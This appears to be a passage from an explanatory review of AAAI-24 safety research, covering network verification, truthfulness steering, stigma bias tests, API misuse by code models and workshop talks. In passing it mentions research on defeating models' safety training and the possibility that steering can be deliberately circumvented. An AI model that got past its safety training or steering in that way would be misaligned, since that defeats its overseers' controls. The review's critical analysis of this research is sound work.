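The table lists a reference figure beside the share of the input range that the method marked as safe. For the two small networks, the reference is an exact count, which took more than three hours per network. For the other two, it is an estimate from a million random inputs, which doesn't show where the safe inputs are.

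| Network | Marked as safe | Reference figure | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network A | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 seconds |
| Small test network B | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 64.7% | 67.6% | 60.6 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 97.5% | 99.3% | 26.9 seconds |

The method marked two other networks, one for navigation and one for collision avoidance, as completely safe for the rule in question. A formal verification tool confirmed both results.

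The paper also has a theorem about how much of the safe area the method will find. With these settings, the theorem requires each box to cover more than 0.5% of the full range, so a map must have fewer than 200 boxes. The safe maps for the four networks in the table had between 251 and 2,462 boxes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. How close the maps come to the reference figures is better evidence that they are nearly complete.

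A marked box is guaranteed to be at least 99.5% safe, but the remaining 0.5% can still span most of each input's range. The robot navigation network has 22 inputs, and in a 22-dimensional box, a corner that covers 79% of the range of every input takes up only about 0.5% of the volume. The calculation also treats all inputs in a box as equally likely, whereas a robot may meet some of them far more often than others, and an attacker would look for the unsafe ones. The guarantee is therefore weaker than formal verification, which covers every input. ε-ProVe could quickly find boxes that are probably safe, and a formal tool could then check the most important ones.

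### From a model to a vehicle

None of the three papers tested its method on a physical vehicle or robot, where their failure rates would be high. If a car passed 60 pedestrians an hour and made one set of predictions for each, a 95% guarantee would allow about three pedestrians an hour to leave their circles. Most of those errors wouldn't cause a collision, but a developer would still want them much rarer. With the basic conformal rule, a limit that fails only once in a million times needs at least 999,999 recorded walks, all under the same conditions as the walk being predicted.

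A proof about a network also applies only to the inputs that the network receives. Under Marzari and colleagues' rule, the navigation network must not choose a particular unsafe action in certain situations, such as when an obstacle is in front of the robot. If a dirty sensor fails to detect the obstacle, the network receives an input that the rule doesn't cover, and the robot can hit the obstacle without contradicting the proof. The proof also assumes that the computer carries out the network's calculations correctly, which the bit flips studied in Jeju would prevent. A safety case for the whole robot therefore needs separate evidence about its sensors, computer and brakes.

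A guarantee is still useful to the engineers who must produce that evidence, because it gives them specific assumptions to check once the system is in use. Engineers using conformal prediction can record how often pedestrians leave their circles. A 95% guarantee allows for about 50 failures in 1,000 walks, so 100 failures would be a strong sign that people on the street no longer walk like those in the recorded data.

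## Language models at AAAI-24: experiments, talks and a panel

Guarantees like these need an exact rule for what counts as a failure, such as a pedestrian leaving a circle. There is no such rule for deciding whether a sentence is misleading or prejudiced, so language model researchers usually have to run experiments and judge the answers. Three papers in AAAI-24's safety track did this for truthfulness, social stigma and code. The track also included work on defeating models' safety training. Elsewhere at the conference, the Responsible Language Models workshop met on 26 February, and two of the ten invited talks listed in AIhub's *What’s coming up at #AAAI2024?* (2024) had generative models or generative AI in their titles.

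None of this was part of a SafeAI programme. The models tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are not estimates for the models people use in December 2026.

### Pushing a model towards true answers

A language model sometimes gives a false answer even though its internal calculations contain signs that the answer is false. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use those signs in *Truth Forest*. They showed a model questions with true and false answers, cut each answer off at a random point, and recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) in each attention head, a part of the model that relates words to one another.

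They then trained three simple classifiers for each head to separate true answers from false ones. Each classifier finds a direction, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more likely the answer is to be true. The researchers kept the three directions at right angles so that each would pick up something different, then combined them. While the model wrote new answers, they pushed the activations of the 48 most accurate heads a set amount in the combined direction. The model needed no further training.

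They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They fitted the directions on one half of the questions and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They used a separate GPT model to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. All four models in the table have 7 billion parameters. The informativeness figures are the paper's combined score divided by its truth score.

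| Model | True, before | True, after | Informative, before | Informative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.6% | 55.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 40.8% | 74.5% | 92% | 75% |
| Vicuna | 59.1% | 88.8% | 94% | 89% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 63.0% | 84.9% | 93% | 90% |

LLaMA scored 31.6% when pushed in a random direction, so the choice of direction matters. The best version of an earlier method reached 45.4%. Most of the improvement over the unmodified model came from cutting the answers at random points, which alone raised LLaMA's combined score from 29.6% to 49.7%. The extra directions added only half a point.

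It is less clear that the models became better informed. They were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and the judge could accept that reply as true. Among the trick questions about people, at least ten of the 14 answers that the method corrected in Llama 2-Chat became "I have no comment". The unmodified model had answered Hillary Clinton when asked for the surname of a happily married singer and writer called Hillary. Declining is better than naming the wrong person, but it doesn't show that the model had the right name stored. On Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions, multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 43.9% to 44.3%. These results are good evidence that the method helps models avoid tempting falsehoods on one benchmark, but very weak evidence that it makes them more truthful in general.

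### Prejudice against 93 groups

Most tests of bias in language models cover race, gender and a few other characteristics that the law protects. *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues at IBM Research, 2023) uses a list of 93 stigmas that social scientists had documented in the United States, including having facial scars, living in a trailer park and choosing not to have children. The team inserted each stigma into 37 everyday questions, such as whether to hire someone after an interview. Each question has a plain version, an encouraging version (the candidate is a perfect fit) and a doubtful version (the user doesn't know what to do). Another 37 questions mention no stigma, which brings the total to 37 × 93 × 3 + 37 = 10,360 prompts.

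The researchers tested two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. In one set-up, the model answered directly with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". In the other, it first reasoned step by step, and the software chose the model's words partly at random. Depending on the model and the set-up, between 45% and 59% of the answers went against the person with the stigma.

That range is hard to interpret by itself, because a model may tend to give one answer whatever the question. Flan-T5 answered no to most of the direct questions. A no counts as biased when the question is whether to renew someone's lease, but not when it is whether to refuse them health care. The questions without a stigma help to separate bias from this tendency, and the table shows how often Flan-T5 gave the unfavourable answer to them.

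| How the model answered | Unfavourable answer | Stigma mentioned | No stigma mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | No | 84% | 22% |
| Directly | Yes | 7% | 0% |
| Step by step | No | 59% | 12% |
| Step by step | Yes | 49% | 36% |

The first row is the most worrying. Flan-T5 usually recommended hiring someone or renting to them when the question included no details about the person, but usually recommended against it when the question mentioned a stigma. Encouragement reduced the 84% to 47%, still more than twice the rate without a stigma. But part of the difference could come from adding any personal detail at all, because for the control the team removed the sentence about the person instead of replacing it with a harmless detail, such as brown hair.

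The scoring also makes errors in both directions. In one of the 600 step-by-step answers the researchers read, the model wrote that it did not provide medical services to fundamentalist Christians, then answered no to the question of whether to refuse. The automatic count treats that answer as unbiased. Sex offenders and drug dealers were among the groups that received the most unfavourable answers, but not everyone would call all of those answers prejudiced. Nagireddy and colleagues acknowledge that hiring some drug users may be illegal. Results for step-by-step answers could also vary by more than ten percentage points between random runs, so a single run would be a poor basis for comparing two models.

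Researchers are still finding new kinds of bias to measure. Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah's study of covert dialect bias in language models won a best paper award at the 2026 AIES, a conference on AI ethics, and AIhub interviewed them that December.

### Code that works but isn't reliable

Programmers usually call ready-made commands through an application programming interface (API), and many of these commands come with rules. For example, a program that writes to a file should close the file afterwards and specify what to do if writing fails. Code that ignores the rules may work when tested but crash or lose data months later.

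For *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2023) collected 1,208 questions about 18 Java APIs from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They gave the questions to several models and checked the answers against 41 rules. Some prompts contained no example, some included an example that used a different API, and some included a correct example of the same API. The table shows the share of compilable code that broke a rule.

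| Model | No example | Unrelated example | Correct example of the same API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 70% | 54% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 61% | 64% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 46% | 58% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (instruct) | 48% | 59% | 38% |

Only 9% of Llama 2's answers contained code that would compile, so its 7% misuse rate is not a success. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in every column. A correct example helped most of the models. For GPT-3.5, it worked far better than giving the rules in words, which left the misuse rate at 65%.

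These figures can't resolve the question in the title. Zhong and Wang wanted cases that people get wrong, so they kept only questions whose posted human answer misused the API. The human answers would therefore all fail by design. An earlier study they cite found misuse in 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers, but it covered a different set of questions. The 69% for GPT-4 also doesn't estimate how often it misused APIs on typical questions. The checker reads the code without running it, so it detects a risk rather than an actual failure, since the rest of a program might handle the error.

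By 2026 many coding tools worked as agents that compiled and tested their code before handing it over, whereas Zhong and Wang mostly judged single answers. But their distinction is still useful, because a test that checks only whether the output is right can easily miss a file left open.

### The Responsible Language Models workshop

Faiza Khan Khattak, Lu Cheng and ten others organised the workshop. They included none of the four people who ran the Jeju workshop. According to the organisers' account in AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 4* (2024), the subjects included transparency, hallucination, bias and privacy. The workshop had 68 registered attendees and accepted 21 papers, six presented as short talks and 15 as posters.

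The best paper award went to *Breaking Free Transformer Models*, which appears from its full title to be about making models generalise better without further training. The runner-up was *Inverse Prompt Engineering for Safety in Large Language Models*.

Filippo Menczer of Indiana University gave the keynote on how misinformation spreads through social networks and how to detect and counter manipulation. Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University spoke about the dangers of language models. Balaraman Ravindran, who also co-chaired the safety track, asked whether the models were ready for legal work in India. Ravindran introduced a Legal Safety Score, which measures both fairness and accuracy, and suggested training models further on legal data. The other invited talks were on inclusive language models, causal representation learning and interpretability.

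The main takeaway was a call for policies that would establish standard procedures for language models before deployment. It came from a panel with members from Google, Microsoft Research, Roche, Borealis AI and Michigan State University. Assurance engineers would recognise the idea from aircraft certification. The organisers' account gives no details of what the procedures should contain.

### Steering a model with averages

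One of the six short talks presented a simpler method related to Truth Forest. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it writes. For instance, the right vector can push a story towards fantasy without retraining the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) proposed an easy way to find such a vector.

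The obvious approach is to run many fantasy stories through the model and average the activations. The trouble is that activations for all kinds of text tend to lie well away from zero, in roughly the same direction. An average over fantasy stories therefore consists largely of this shared offset, which has nothing to do with fantasy. Mean-centring removes it:

steering vector = average for the target text − average for general text

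A real model has hundreds or thousands of activations at each layer, but this example uses two. Suppose the average for general text is (10, 0), the average for fantasy is (10, 3) and the average for sports stories is (10, −3). The first number is the shared offset, and only the second distinguishes the genres. The uncentred fantasy and sports vectors point in much the same direction. Subtracting (10, 0) turns them into (0, 3) and (0, −3), which point in opposite directions.

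Suppose a football story has activations (10, −2). Adding the centred fantasy vector gives (10, 1), which is on the fantasy side and still in the normal range. Adding the uncentred vector gives (20, 1), which has the same second number, but the first has doubled to a value the model may never have processed.

The result was very similar in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the words most closely associated with each vector. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all produced the same five words, including "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy vector produced "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector produced "victorious" and "cheering".

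In the safety test, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small the first half of each toxic comment and steered it with a vector from a set of "loving" texts. Two automatic classifiers scored the continuations as less toxic and more positive when the vector was centred than when it wasn't. In another test, the researchers used vectors to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, perform six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. At one layer, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from two tasks, capitals and translation from English to French. Centring didn't help at every layer.

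The method also relies on everything except the target behaviour averaging out. If all the fantasy stories were also written in short sentences, the vector would push the model towards short sentences too. The toxicity scores also don't show whether a steered model remains good at other work, or whether someone could deliberately get around the steering. Researchers were still building steering vectors from differences between averages in 2025, including for traits such as flattery.

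### Invited talks and panels

Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology spoke about hallucination, when a model produces false or unsupported statements. The Canadian research institute Amii, whose staff attended, summarises Fung's argument in *Highlights from AAAI 2024* (2024). Fung traced hallucination to the data and to the way developers train and run the model. Fung also discussed remedies, including self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, and knowledge grounding, which ties the answer to reliable information.

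Later work has concentrated on incentives. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that some errors are unavoidable after a model's initial training, and that later training makes matters worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Vempala proposes a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scores −1, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for admitting uncertainty. Under this rule, many of Truth Forest's "I have no comment" answers would have scored better than the wrong answers they replaced.

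Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that generative models lack memory, reasoning and the ability to plan at several levels, according to Amii. He proposed "objective-driven" AI instead. The abstract for a similar talk in Cannes two weeks earlier, WAICF's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), describes the central part of such a system as a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can choose the sequence that best meets its objectives. LeCun proposed predicting a simplified representation of what comes next in a video rather than every detail.

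Amii's summary doesn't mention safety in connection with this talk. But a month later at Harvard, LeCun (2024) included "steerable and safe" among the aims on the title slide of *Objective-Driven AI*. A designer could in principle write safety conditions into the objectives, but these conditions would protect people only if the world model predicted the dangers correctly. LeCun has kept to this approach. In a conversation with Manyika about AI for science, he describes working entirely on systems that make predictions in abstract representations (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

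Raquel Urtasun, head of the self-driving company Waabi, argued that generative AI could make self-driving technology safer and faster to develop, including through simulation. Amii's staff saw Waabi's system display its predicted paths for nearby road users. Investigators could examine those predictions after an accident. Being able to do so is useful evidence for a safety case, although it doesn't show that the predictions are right.

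Ashok Goel of Georgia Tech chaired the panel on AI strategy and policy on 23 February. AAAI (2024) planned it to compare national research programmes and policies, mostly American ones. AI-ALOE's *Ashok During AAAI 2024 Panel* (2024), a short recap from the institute Goel directs, confirms what each speaker covered. James Donlon and Michael Littman of the US National Science Foundation explained its AI institutes and how national initiatives come about. Kiri Wagstaff, then an AI fellow in Congress, covered current and possible US policies, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales compared them with those of other countries. The recap records no recommendations or disagreements, so it is evidence of the agenda but not of anyone's position on AI safety. AAAI also held a panel on 24 February, "Implications of LLMs", with Christopher Manning, Subbarao Kambhampati, Sheila McIlraith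 and Charles Sutton, but its programme gives no abstract.
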